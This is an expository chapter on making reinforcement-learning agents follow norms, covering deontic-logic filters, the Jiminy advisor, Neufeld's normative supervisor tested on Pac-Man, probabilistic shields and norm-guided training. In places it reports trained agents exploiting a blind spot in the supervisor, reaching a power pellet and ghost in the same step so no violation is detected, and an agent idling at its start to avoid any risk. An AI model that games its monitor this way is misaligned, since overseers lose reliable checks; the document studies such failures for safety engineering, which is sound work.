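Rule c is a counts-as norm, and e is a defeater. When the filter checks waiting, it derives "giving-way" from c. It then fails to prove O(not-block) from b, because e opposes b and no stronger obligation rule defeats e. Standing in front of the exit therefore no longer violates B. While waiting, the robot also doesn't touch anyone, enter the ward or make a noise, so waiting is fully compliant.

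The filter removes reversing and crossing, so the robot waits, even though reversing would bring a task reward of 5 and waiting brings only 1. Small changes in the Q-values don't affect its choice, because waiting is the only action left.

The exception covers all three steps of the wait and ends when the person has passed. It would also cover a nurse who stops beside the robot to make a long phone call, so the hospital may want to add a time limit. It will certainly want a rule for fires:

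- a: alarm ⇒O not-block
- a > e

When the alarm rings, rule a defeats the exception, and the program can prove O(not-block) again.

| Norms in force | Reverse violates | Cross violates | Wait violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four norms, unranked | H | P and N | B |
| The four norms, ranked | H | P and N | B |
| With the exception for giving way | H | P and N | Nothing |
| With the exception, while the alarm rings | H | P and N | B |

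So the junction is a deadlock again during an alarm. The hospital could add exceptions for alarms, but it would need one for P and another for N to make crossing compliant.

### The Jiminy advisor

Someone has to write these exceptions, and the fire officer and the nurses may disagree about them. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a software component that represents each stakeholder by a separate set of norms, works through such disagreements and recommends an action.

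Jiminy first checks whether the situation is morally sensitive and whether some action is acceptable under everyone's norms. For example, a hospital building that detects smoke could sound the alarm or alert the nurses' station. If all the stakeholders' norms recommend the alarm, Jiminy recommends it.

Otherwise it builds arguments. An argument is a chain of norms that leads from the facts to a conclusion, and it can attack another argument by contradicting its conclusion or by showing that one of its norms doesn't apply. A set of arguments that can be accepted together is called an extension. Jiminy faces a dilemma when there are several extensions and their obligations conflict. It tries to resolve the dilemma in three steps:

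1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments together, since some of them may defeat others.
2. It merges the sets of norms, so that one argument can combine norms from several stakeholders.
3. If the dilemma remains, it applies norms of its own, which state whose view takes precedence in the given circumstances.

Merging the stakeholders' norms can produce arguments that no stakeholder could make alone. Liao and colleagues use the example of a smart speaker that picks up signs of a serious danger to society. Under the manufacturer's norms, it should collect data without the users' permission. The law's norms require any company doing business in Norway to comply with European data protection rules, but they don't establish that this manufacturer does business there. That follows from another of the manufacturer's norms, which counts a company registered in Norway as doing business there. The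 merged norms therefore yield an argument against the manufacturer's recommendation to collect the data.

The same step could produce an exception for the hospital robot. Suppose the fire officer allows stops of less than a minute in front of the exit, and the manufacturer specifies that a robot giving way moves on within twenty seconds. Together these norms show that waiting is acceptable, though neither is enough alone. If combining them didn't show this, Jiminy could still apply a norm of its own, for example that the fire officer takes precedence while an alarm is ringing.

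Jiminy can also handle some practical conflicts, because its designers list which statements are incompatible, even if neither negates the other. In the speaker example, they list protecting privacy as incompatible with reporting a threat. But the list contains only pairs, and it stays the same in every situation. At the hospital junction, the robot can obey any two of its norms together, so no pair belongs on the list. At the smaller junction, where a trolley stops the robot from reversing, a designer could list "stay out of the ward" and "keep the exit clear" as incompatible. But Jiminy would then treat them as incompatible in an empty corridor too.

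Even after all three steps, two or more recommendations may be equally well supported. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and say voting methods share it. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes an earlier version of the system, which used a ranking of values to choose between the extensions. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. One extension recommends alerting the police, and the other recommends not alerting them.

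The arguments for alerting the police promote legality and health. Those against promote responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the consumer's good and health. The assumed ranking puts legality first and health last. There are two ways to use it:

- On the "democratic" principle, one side is at least as good as the other if, for each of the other side's values, it has one that ranks at least as high. The side for alerting the police wins, because only that side has legality.
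- On the "elitist" principle, one side is at least as good as the other if none of its values ranks below some particular value on the other side. Both sides include health, the lowest value, so each is at least as good as the other and they tie.

So whether the home calls the police depends on a technical choice about how to compare sets of values, and few families would know that anyone had made it. The 2023 version avoids a fixed ranking of values or stakeholders because people may not agree on one. Its stakeholder-selection norms can be more specific, but someone still has to write them.

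### What happens to a defeated norm

The best argument for letting one norm override another is that the program can show the reasons for its decision. If the fire officer asks why the robot stood in front of the exit, the program can show the exception that applied, and that a person was within two metres and the alarm was not sounding. Jiminy can also show why it recommended one action over another, by listing the arguments it accepted and those that defeated their rivals. If the officer disagrees, the hospital can change the exception without retraining the robot. Neufeld and colleagues point out that when the norms are part of what an agent has learned, even a small change means training it again from scratch.

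But the violation record will not include the blocked exit. As with the short corridor, a robot trained with penalties has no reason to take a quieter route, even if it blocks the exit forty times a day. That is acceptable if the hospital thinks these stops are harmless, but not if it considers them only the least bad option.

When a norm is defeated, its contrary-to-duty obligations don't arise either. Governatori and colleagues write such obligations as a chain. In one of their examples, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days or, failing that, pay 5% interest or, failing that, 10%. Each later duty arises only if the program can prove the earlier one and finds that the customer hasn't fulfilled it. The program therefore correctly derives no duty to pay interest for a premium customer whom the shop has released from the deadline.

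The hospital may not want this result if its rule is "keep the exit clear or, failing that, notify the fire officer". While the exception applies, the program can't prove the duty to keep the exit clear, so the duty to notify the officer never arises. As with entering the ward, the hospital can attach the duty to notify to the act of blocking the exit. It can also save the theorem prover's log, which shows the defeated rules even when there is no violation.

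### Exceptions that nobody has written

The more serious objection is that stakeholders have to predict the morally sensitive situations in which a norm should give way. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that laws don't cover every future danger either, and that people can amend a set of norms when a new kind of case arises.

Neufeld and colleagues tried this kind of amendment in the video game Pac-Man. They forbade the agent to eat blue ghosts, but it sometimes had no compliant move, for instance when it was trapped in a corner. From the supervisor's reports of each violation, they identified four places in the maze where compliance might be impossible, and they added a norm to keep Pac-Man away from them. The average number of blue ghosts eaten per game fell from 0.01 to 0.00, but that is a drop from about one ghost in 100 games to none in 100, which could be chance. The share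 of games won fell from 94% to 87%.

The experiment shows how violation reports can reveal a problem that the designers missed. But the method can't reveal contradictory norms that nobody has ranked, because those cases produce no violation in the logic. The method is also a poor way to discover that a robot has no safe option during a fire.

Alcaraz also sees a problem of scale, because designers often have to write the norms by hand, and finding the reasons that suspend a norm or restore it may be even harder. He therefore proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically, for use with π-NoCCHIO, his system for training agents under Jiminy-style supervision. This could save designers a lot of work, but the algorithm can learn only from the cases in its data. In a deadlock that neither the designers nor the data covered, the filter has no exception to apply, so every action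 still counts as a violation.

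## What does a filter choose once it has ruled out every action?

When every action breaks a rule and no exception applies, a filter needs a fallback. The normative supervisor chooses what Neufeld and colleagues call the lesser of two evils. It counts the rules each action breaks and passes the agent the actions that break the fewest. This is easy to compute, but the choice depends on what the program counts. At the hospital junction, this method leads the robot to touch a person.

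### One step of the supervisor

The supervisor sits between the part of a trained agent that works out its current state and the policy that picks an action. Its developers tested it on Pac-Man, a game in which a character moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids ghosts. When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared and Pac-Man can eat them too. The developers added a norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

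Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3) and can go west, go east or stop. One scared ghost is next to it at (3, 3), and another is around the corner at (1, 4). The supervisor then takes these steps:

1. It translates the state into facts, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts.
2. It adds the norm, along with rules that link the norm to particular moves. A ghost is "in range" of a move if it is at most one cell from where the move would take Pac-Man. If a scared ghost is in range and eating ghosts is forbidden, the move is forbidden too.
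3. The theorem prover, SPINdle, works out which obligations it can prove.
4. The supervisor removes the moves that SPINdle has proved to be forbidden.
5. If any moves are left, the policy picks the one with the highest Q-value. If none are left, the supervisor gives each move a score.

In this example, the filter rules out every action. Going east takes Pac-Man into a ghost's cell. If Pac-Man stops, that ghost may move into its cell, and if it goes west, the other ghost may do the same. None of these moves is certain to end with Pac-Man eating a ghost, but the developers chose a cautious rule that treats any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation.

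The supervisor also ends up with an empty list if SPINdle fails to return a full set of conclusions, for instance because the rules contradict each other. A mistake in the rules can therefore trigger the same fallback as a real deadlock.

To score a move, the supervisor adds the assumption that the move is obligatory and runs SPINdle again. Any rule that forbids the move conflicts with this assumption, and SPINdle logs the rule as "defeated". It logs rules that take effect as "applied". The score is the number of applied rules minus the number of defeated rules, which the developers interpret as norms complied with minus norms violated.

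Each of Pac-Man's three moves defeats one rule, so their scores are equal. When moves tie for the highest score, the supervisor passes them all to the policy, and Pac-Man makes the one with the highest Q-value.

### Two ways to count

If c(s, a) is the number of norms that action a complies with in state s and v(s, a) is the number it violates, the 2021 score is

score(s, a) = c(s, a) − v(s, a).

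A later version of the supervisor ignores compliance. It counts the applicable rules that conflict with each action and picks the action with the fewest, which is the one with the lowest v(s, a) in the notation above.

The two methods agree if the same n norms apply whatever the agent does. Then c = n − v, so the score is n − 2v, and the action with the fewest violations has the highest score. At the hospital junction all four norms always apply. Reversing and waiting each score 4 − 2 = 2, and crossing scores 4 − 4 = 0.

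They can give different results if some actions make extra norms apply. Under the 2021 score, an action that violates one norm and complies with none scores −1. An action that violates two norms and complies with three scores +1, so it ranks higher even though it has more violations.

This could easily happen in the hospital. Suppose the managers add three norms that apply to robots only inside the ward: drive at walking pace, dim your lights and keep away from the beds. The robot would obey all three while crossing.

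| Action | Norms complied with | Norms violated | 2021 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The robot now crosses the ward because the managers have added rules to protect the patients there. Under the 2021 score, a norm about how to behave after a violation can reward the agent for committing the violation. The later method avoids this by counting only violations, so it is better, and the rest of this section uses that method except where the 2021 score is mentioned.

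### The Pac-Man tests

In the 2021 tests, the maze measured 20 by 11 cells and contained 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which moved at random. Pac-Man gained 10 points for each food pellet and lost 1 point per step. It gained 500 points for eating all the food and lost 500 if it collided with a ghost that wasn't scared. Eating a scared ghost earned 200 points, so obeying the norm meant giving up points. The highest possible score was 2,170 points with ghosts and 1,370 without.

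Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies without norms. The "safe" policy avoided all ghosts, because its training didn't distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. The "hungry" policy learned to eat scared ghosts. The team attached the supervisor only after training, although Neufeld later used it during training to assign penalties. They ran six tests of 100 games each.

| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
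|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe | Eat no ghosts | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry | Eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

With the hungry policy, the supervisor reduced the number of ghosts eaten from 170 in 100 games to none. The average score fell by about 290 points, but Pac-Man won slightly more games than before. The perfect record was partly luck. When the team later ran 1,000 games with the same policy and norm, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts, which is still far below the policy's usual rate.

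The supervisor's violation reports showed that Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two scared ghosts. It then ate whichever ghost its policy preferred. The hungry policy had learned to eat ghosts for 200 points each, so falling back on it left the choice to the same preference that the norm was supposed to restrain.

If the norm covers only blue ghosts, this trap can't occur, but the one in the corner still can. The team also found that Pac-Man sometimes ate a blue ghost without being in a deadlock. This happened when Pac-Man reached a power pellet and the ghost at the same moment. The ghost wasn't scared yet when the supervisor checked the move, so no norm forbade the move. A fallback can't prevent this because the supervisor detects no violation. The developers compare it to an agent that acts unethically because it can't recognise that the act is unethical.

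The added norm forbids moving towards any of the four danger spots while a ghost is near that spot. It made little difference in the later runs of 1,000 games. With or without the norm, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts and won about 90% of its games. The agent had more training by then, which may have kept it away from those spots anyway.

The tests show that a filter can enforce a simple prohibition on an agent that has learned to violate it. They provide little evidence on whether counting violations is a good way to choose between different kinds, because most of the tests used only one norm.

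### A case where counting works

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game that does require such a choice. A merchant travels through a forest to a market and collects wood and ore on the way. In some areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, try to escape or negotiate by giving up its goods. It has two norms:

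- do not be in a dangerous area;
- if you are in a dangerous area, negotiate.

The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant can't leave home without passing through a dangerous area, and once it is there, every action violates the first norm. Negotiating violates only that norm, but fighting and trying to escape also violate the second, so they have two violations each. With the supervisor, the merchant gives up its goods and then avoids the next dangerous area, as the designers wanted.

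The researchers compared this with formulas in linear temporal logic, which specify the sequences of states an agent may go through. A formula that requires the merchant to obey both norms forbids it from ever being in danger, so the merchant can never leave home. If the designers drop the first norm and keep only the duty to negotiate, the formula lets the merchant walk through both dangerous areas. They picked the best paths under these formulas by hand because the software for enforcing the formulas was still in development. The comparison therefore shows what the formulas allow, but not how well an agent would learn to follow them.

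Counting violations works here because someone wrote a norm that applies once the first violation has occurred, and that norm separates the better action from the worse ones. None of the hospital's four norms does this.

### Why the hospital robot touches a person

At the junction, crossing violates two norms, so the supervisor rejects it. Reversing violates only H, the norm against touching a person, and waiting violates only B, the norm against blocking the fire exit. Waiting would block the exit for three steps, but the supervisor checks one step at a time and counts one violation.

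Reversing and waiting therefore tie, and the policy determines which one the robot does. If the policy's Q-values reflect the task rewards in the example, reversing is worth 5 and waiting 1, so the robot reverses and brushes against the person.

The two actions are equal only in the number of norms they violate. Nobody at the hospital has decided that touching a person is no worse than standing briefly in front of a fire exit. If the two actions were equally bad, the robot might as well choose the one that gets its work done.

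If the task reward decides, a change to the robot's job can also change how it treats people. Suppose that, to reduce wear on the robot's motors, the hospital raises the reward for waiting from 1 to 6. After retraining, the robot will wait at the junction. That may be a better result, but the norms haven't changed, and the hospital only meant to protect the motors. If it reverses the change, the robot will start brushing against people again.

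The norms explain why the robot didn't cross, but it reversed instead of waiting only because reversing was better for the delivery.

### The same norms in different words

Suppose the hospital replaces H with two norms: "do not touch a person" and "do not come within ten centimetres of a person". Reversing violates both, which brings its total to two. If the robot stays at least ten centimetres from people when crossing or waiting, crossing also has two violations and waiting has one, so the robot waits.

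The second norm is slightly stricter than H, but it gives no new reason against reversing, because a robot that touches someone has always come within ten centimetres of them. The choice changes because the program counts the same contact twice.

The hospital could also combine P and N into one norm, "do not disturb anyone", and define disturbing someone to include both entering the ward and making a noise. The combined norm forbids the same things, but crossing now violates one norm instead of two.

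| How the hospital writes its norms | Reverse | Cross | Wait | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four norms | 1 | 2 | 1 | Reverse, because of its task reward |
| H as two norms | 2 | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| P and N as one norm | 1 | 1 | 1 | Reverse, because of its task reward |
| Both changes | 2 | 1 | 1 | Cross, because of its task reward |

Any of the three actions can win, although the hospital wants to prevent much the same things each time.

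Part of this problem is easy to fix by counting obligations instead of rules. If two departments both write "do not touch a person", a robot that touches someone violates two rules but only one obligation, because both rules support the same obligation. Splitting a norm by cases is also harmless. If one norm forbids touching patients and another forbids touching staff, touching a patient violates only one of them.

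But counting obligations doesn't help with the ten-centimetre norm, because it is a separate obligation. A designer could have the program ignore any violation that follows from another, so that it counts the contact once. This still wouldn't settle how to count P and N, because neither violation follows from the other: a robot can enter the ward quietly or make a noise outside it. It is reasonable to treat them either as two harms or as two forms of one harm.

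The 2021 score is even more sensitive to wording, because it counts the rules in SPINdle's log. These include the rules that link a norm to particular moves, such as the one that forbids going east when a scared ghost is in range. The score can therefore change with how a programmer writes the definitions, even if the norms stay the same.

Designers could try to write their norms so that each covers one harm and all the harms are about equally serious. This might work for a short list by a single author, but it is much harder when the norms come from the law, the manufacturer and the ward. It is also confusing to use the number of norms to express how serious a harm is. A nurse who reads two norms about contact with people has no reason to suspect that they make contact twice as bad as blocking an exit.

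### Stopping or calling a human

Instead of counting violations, the robot could stop. Stopping is a common safety measure for machines and makes the robot predictable, but norms can forbid it too. At the junction, stopping would block the fire exit. It was also one of the three forbidden moves in the Pac-Man example, and the car in the one-way street isn't allowed to stop either.

A designer could exempt stopping from all the norms, so that the filter always has an action left. The robot would then wait at the junction, which is probably better than touching someone. But it would also wait there during a fire, and the record would show no violation. It is safer to make stopping the default in a deadlock and still record the norms it violates. This is reasonable for a slow robot in a building where stopping seldom hurts anyone, but on a motorway stopping may be the most dangerous action.

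The robot could also hand the decision to a human. A remote operator may notice things the robot can't, such as an empty ward, and can ask the approaching person to step aside. The robot didn't have that option, and it may end the deadlock.

However, the robot still has to do something until the operator answers. If that takes twenty seconds, the robot has in effect chosen to wait. The call may also break a norm. Calling out loud violates N, and sending the operator a video of the corridor may violate a norm about patients' privacy. The designer therefore has to include the call among the robot's actions and check it like any other. Calling for help works best before the robot reaches the junction, when waiting for an answer doesn't block anything.

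### Shields that compare actions with the safest one

Researchers who work on the physical safety of learning agents have a similar problem. They use a component called a shield, which blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state, such as a collision. If a shield blocks every action with a risk above 10%, it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Let p(a) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a and acts as safely as possible afterwards, and let p* be the lowest of these probabilities in the current state. The shield has a setting δ between 0 and 1, and it allows action a when

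δ × p(a) ≤ p*.

Suppose three actions have risks of 20%, 25% and 60%. A fixed limit of 10% would block all of them. With δ = 0.8, the shield makes these comparisons:

- 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, which is below 0.20, so it allows the first action.
- 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, which equals 0.20, so it allows the second.
- 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, which is above 0.20, so it blocks the third.

A shield of this type never blocks every action. The safest action always passes, because multiplying its risk by δ, which is at most 1, can't raise it. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

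Some newer shields use a fixed safety threshold and relax it only when no action meets it. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows any action that gives the agent a high enough probability of staying safe for a set number of steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability is within κ of the safest action's. In the example, the three actions have an 80%, 75% and 40% chance of staying safe. If the shield requires 90% and κ is 5 percentage points, it allows the first two. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar fallback.

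These fallbacks always leave the agent an action, but they don't guarantee that the agent will be safe overall. With δ = 0.5, a shield in a state where the lowest risk is 40% allows risks of up to 80%, so the absolute risk it allows grows as the lowest available risk rises. Risks can also add up over several steps. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent takes only actions that a relative shield allows and still exceeds the overall limit on risk.

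They also prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on the overall risk without interfering with some sufficiently safe policy. In their proof, the limit is 50%, and the agent is equally likely to reach either of two states, each with a safe action and a disastrous one. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one state stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. When the agent reaches one state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield allows the disastrous action in both states, the risk may exceed the limit, and if it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a policy that takes the disastrous action only there and was therefore safe enough.

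At the hospital junction, a relative shield is less useful than counting. If "unsafe" means violating any norm, each of the three actions is unsafe with probability 1. The shield allows them all, and the robot reverses because that has the highest task reward. If "unsafe" means only touching a person, the shield blocks reversing and allows the other two. The robot then drives noisily through the ward, because that has a higher task reward than waiting and the shield ignores the other three norms.

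## Should the agent minimise violations over its whole future?

A filter added after training couldn't keep the car out of the one-way street that ends at a private road, because turning into that street violated no norm. To avoid the deadlock, the car has to consider later violations when it chooses a turn. It can learn to do this with Q-values, which can estimate future violations as well as future rewards.

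### Training with the filter switched on

The simplest change is to leave the filter on during training, so that the agent learns to do its job using only the actions the filter allows. Neufeld tried this in a small version of Pac-Man with a 5 by 3 grid, 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost that Pac-Man must not eat.

| Filter in training | Filter in play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
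|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Off | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| On | Off | 54.8% | 223 | 0.478 |
| On | On | 80.5% | 417 | 0.138 |

Adding the filter after training stopped Pac-Man from eating the ghost, but the agent then won fewer than half its games because it had learned to rely on moves it could no longer make.

Training with the filter on and then removing it also gave poor results. The agent had never tried the forbidden moves, so their Q-values stayed at the starting value of 0. In a state where all the permitted moves had negative Q-values, a forbidden move had the highest Q-value.

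Keeping the filter on throughout raised the share of wins to 80.5%, but Pac-Man still ate ghosts and the supervisor reported no violations. The agent had learned to exploit the loophole from the earlier tests by reaching the power pellet and the ghost in the same step. When Neufeld added a norm against entering the power pellet's cell, the agent won 81.2% of its games and ate no ghosts.

The problem is more serious in the larger maze, where Pac-Man can get trapped between two scared ghosts and earns points for eating one. After training with the filter on, the "hungry" agent played without it and ate 0.76 blue and 0.77 orange ghosts per game, almost as many as an agent that had never had a filter. The filter doesn't change the agent's reward in a deadlock, so the agent has no reason to avoid the next deadlock.

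### A second reward for the norms

Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, gives the agent such a reason. After each step in training, the supervisor checks the action, and the agent receives a second reward alongside its task reward:

Rnorm(s, a) = −1 if viol(s, a) ≠ ∅, and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns two Q-values for every action. The task value estimates the future task reward, as before. The norm value estimates the total penalty, so it is never above 0. If an action is certain to lead to exactly one violation, three steps later, its norm value is −0.9³ = −0.729 with a discount factor of 0.9.

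The agent considers only the actions with the highest norm value and, of those, takes the one with the highest task value. At the last junction, the turn towards the one-way street has a negative norm value, because the car will then violate a norm whatever it does next. The other turn has a norm value of 0, so the car takes it, however much longer that road is.

The agent keeps the two values apart so that it can't trade one for the other. As Alcaraz points out, if an agent subtracts penalties from a task reward that has no upper limit, a large enough reward will make any violation worthwhile.

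In the miniature game, the norm-guided agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000. Without a filter, it won 82.0% of them and ate 0.142 ghosts per game, a sixth of the original rate, though Neufeld concedes that this falls well short of ending the behaviour. With the filter on during play as well, the agent had the best results of all, winning 86.3% of its games and eating only one ghost in total, through the loophole.

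Putting the norms strictly first can also stop an agent from doing its task. The larger maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent has to estimate them from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest food pellet. When Neufeld ranked the norms first there, Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it ran no risk of a violation. Similarly, if every route carried some risk of a violation, a hospital robot might stay in its charging bay however large the reward for its task.

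### Why the size of the penalty doesn't matter

Any negative number would work as well as −1 for the penalty. Neufeld proves that a policy with the best possible norm value under one negative penalty also has the best possible norm value under every other.

Let D(π) be the expected discounted number of non-compliant steps under a policy π. If each of these steps receives a negative penalty p, the policy's norm value is p × D(π). Changing the penalty to another negative number q multiplies every policy's norm value by q/p, which is positive, so the order of the policies stays the same. For example, if D is 2 for one policy and 3 for another, their norm values are −2 and −3 with a penalty of −1, and −100 and −150 with a penalty of −50, so the first policy is better in both cases.

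The result depends on keeping the penalty separate from the task reward. The robot that chose between a short corridor, with a reward of 10 and a 30% risk of deadlock, and a long one, with a reward of 8, subtracted penalties from its task reward. A penalty of 10 reduced the short corridor's expected value to 7, so the robot took the long one. A penalty of 5 would have reduced it only to 8.5, and the robot would have kept using the short corridor.

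A norm-guided robot compares the norm values first. With a penalty of 1, the norm values are −0.3 for the short corridor and 0 for the long one. With a penalty of 50, they are −15 and 0, so the robot takes the long corridor in both cases.

This saves the designer from finding the right number, but the designer also can't adjust the penalty to make the robot more or less tolerant. Even if the short corridor led to a violation only once in a million trips and the long one added an hour to each delivery, a robot with accurate values would take the long one. A designer who finds this excessive can set a threshold, for example −0.01, and have the robot treat all norm values above it as equal. Neufeld sets the threshold at 0, which allows no tolerance.

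The theorem applies only when every non-compliant step carries the same penalty. If some violations carry larger penalties than others, the ratio between the penalties affects what the agent learns.

### Gentle murder

Because every non-compliant step costs the same, the agent can't distinguish a minor offence from a serious one in a deadlock. This causes trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after a violation of another norm. The philosopher James Forrester gave a well-known example in 1984:

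- Do not kill.
- If you kill, kill gently.

The second norm makes a brutal murder worse without excusing a gentle one, because a brutal murderer violates both norms and a gentle murderer still violates the first.

Forrester used the example against standard deontic logic. Suppose Smith is going to kill Jones, and so ought to kill him gently. Killing him gently entails killing him. Under the rule of inheritance, anything that follows from an obligation is also obligatory, so Smith ought to kill Jones.

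Defeasible deontic logic avoids this result. A program can prove an obligation only from a rule that produces it or a fact that states it, and nothing here produces a duty to kill. If Smith kills Jones brutally, the program proves that he ought not to kill and that he ought to be gentle, and finds two violations.

The yes-or-no penalty then discards this information:

| Action | Violations | Penalty |
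|---|---|---|
| Not killing | 0 | 0 |
| Killing gently | 1 | −1 |
| Killing brutally | 2 | −1 |

An agent will learn to avoid killing if it can, but when it can't, it gets the same penalty whether it kills gently or brutally. If both actions lead to the same future, it chooses between them by task reward, and the contrary-to-duty obligation to kill gently has no effect.

The filter handles such norms better because its fallback counts violations. Neufeld tested this on the Pac-Man deadlock in which going west, going east and stopping each broke one norm. An added norm required Pac-Man to stand still if it ate a ghost. Going west or east then broke two norms, while stopping still broke one, so the supervisor allowed only stopping.

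### The travelling merchant

The merchant in the forest also has a contrary-to-duty obligation to negotiate with bandits by giving up its goods if it is in a dangerous area. It earns rewards for collecting goods and bringing them to market, and each move has to take it closer to the market.

When Neufeld trained the merchant with the yes-or-no penalty, the merchant learned the right route, crossing the dangerous area it couldn't avoid and going round the other one. But when the bandits attacked, it fought. Fighting and negotiating both end the attack and make the step non-compliant, so they had the same norm value. Fighting had the higher task value because the merchant kept its goods.

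Neufeld corrected this with information that the supervisor already produces. To check an action, the supervisor works out which norms it violates, so the agent can store the number of violations, v(s, a), at almost no extra cost. It then chooses an action in three steps:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest norm value.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions with the fewest violations in the current state.
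3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest task value.

Fighting and negotiating still tie at the first step. At the second, negotiating has one violation and fighting has two, so the task values no longer affect the choice and the merchant gives up its goods.

Neufeld then tried a map with four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant can either enter the second and meet no more, or go round it and have to cross the other two. The trained merchant entered the second area, although a compliant path was open. It gave up its goods in every area it crossed.

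Each of these results is a single learned route on a small map that Neufeld designed to bring out the problem. They show that the method can produce the intended behaviour, but not how reliably it does so.

### Counting steps instead of violations

Neufeld states exactly what a norm-guided agent minimises. It is the expected non-compliance count, or ENCC, of its policy π:

ENCC(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ × (1 − compl(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

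The sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … that the agent takes when it follows π. The function compl is 1 if the action in step t violates nothing and 0 otherwise, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over chance outcomes. With a penalty of −1, the norm value of a policy is −ENCC(π), so the policy with the highest norm value has the lowest count.

The formula counts non-compliant steps, though Neufeld calls this an expected count of violations. Apart from discounting, each non-compliant step adds 1 to the total, whether the agent violates one norm or six in that step.

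Minimising violations over the agent's whole future can lead to bad choices. Suppose the hospital robot has two ways to get past an obstacle. It can squeeze past a bed, which means touching a patient, entering the ward and making a noise, all in one step. Or it can edge past a fire exit, blocking it for two steps.

| Way past the obstacle | Non-compliant steps | Violations in each step | Total violations |
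|---|---|---|---|
| Past the bed | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Past the fire exit | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The robot squeezes past the bed because doing so takes one non-compliant step instead of two. Counting violations in the current state doesn't help, because the agent uses that count only to choose between actions with equal norm values.

The choice also depends on how the designer divides up time, even when the norms and the building stay the same. Suppose each step lasts five seconds, so the robot blocks the exit for ten seconds. If the designer makes each step last ten seconds instead, both ways take one non-compliant step. The norm values are then equal, so the robot compares the violations, one against three, and edges past the exit.

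Another weakness is that v(s, a) covers only the present. Suppose that, with the ten-second steps, the robot has to choose one corridor earlier between the two ways. Neither choice violates anything yet, so v is 0 for both. Their norm values are equal too, because each leads to one non-compliant step. The task reward therefore decides whether the robot will commit one violation or three.

An agent can avoid these problems by adding up all its violations. Alcaraz does this in π-NoCCHIO, where each violated norm adds −1 to the second reward. He describes Neufeld's agent as if it did the same, although Neufeld's formulas give it −1 for the whole step. With a sum, the robot edges past the exit, because two violations are better than three. It makes the same choice one corridor earlier if there is no discounting. The merchant also negotiates, and no separate count is needed, because the penalty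 is 2 for fighting and 1 for negotiating.

Neufeld considers graded penalties but is wary of them, because someone would have to choose their sizes. This is less of a problem for a plain sum, since multiplying all the penalties by the same number still makes no difference, for the same reason as in the theorem. But the designer has to accept that all violations count equally, and that splitting a norm in two doubles the penalty for breaking it. Splitting doesn't affect the yes-or-no penalty, because a step that violates both halves of a norm gets the same penalty as a step that violates the whole.

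### Late violations count for less

The factor γᵗ gives later violations less weight. This often makes sense for task rewards, since a delivery is worth more now than in an hour. It is harder to justify for violations, because bumping into a patient an hour later hurts them just as much.

The merchant on the map with four dangerous areas shows what can go wrong. Suppose that entering the second area adds one non-compliant step now, and that going round it adds two later. With γ = 0.9, the merchant's choice depends on how far away the later areas are:

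| Non-compliant steps if the merchant goes round | Their discounted total | Total if it enters now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 and 6 steps | 0.729 + 0.531 = 1.260 | 1 | Enter |
| After 7 and 10 steps | 0.478 + 0.349 = 0.827 | 1 | Go round |

In the second case, the merchant breaks the norm twice instead of once, only because the other areas are further away. A violation 22 steps away counts for less than a tenth as much as one now, so the agent would accept ten such violations to avoid one now. If each step takes a second, those ten violations are less than half a minute away.

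Discounting also gives the agent a reason to delay violations. Suppose a robot must eventually block a fire exit for one step, but can put this off for 20 steps by driving in circles. That improves its norm value from −1 to about −0.12. Since the norms come first, the wasted time doesn't count against the delay.

In his 2026 thesis, Alcaraz therefore advises designers to set the discount factor for violations to 1 in any task that ends, whether in a final state or after a fixed number of steps. Distant violations that the agent can't avoid then count in full. The agent can still discount its task reward, because it learns the two Q-values separately. The penalty theorem still holds, because the totals are finite.

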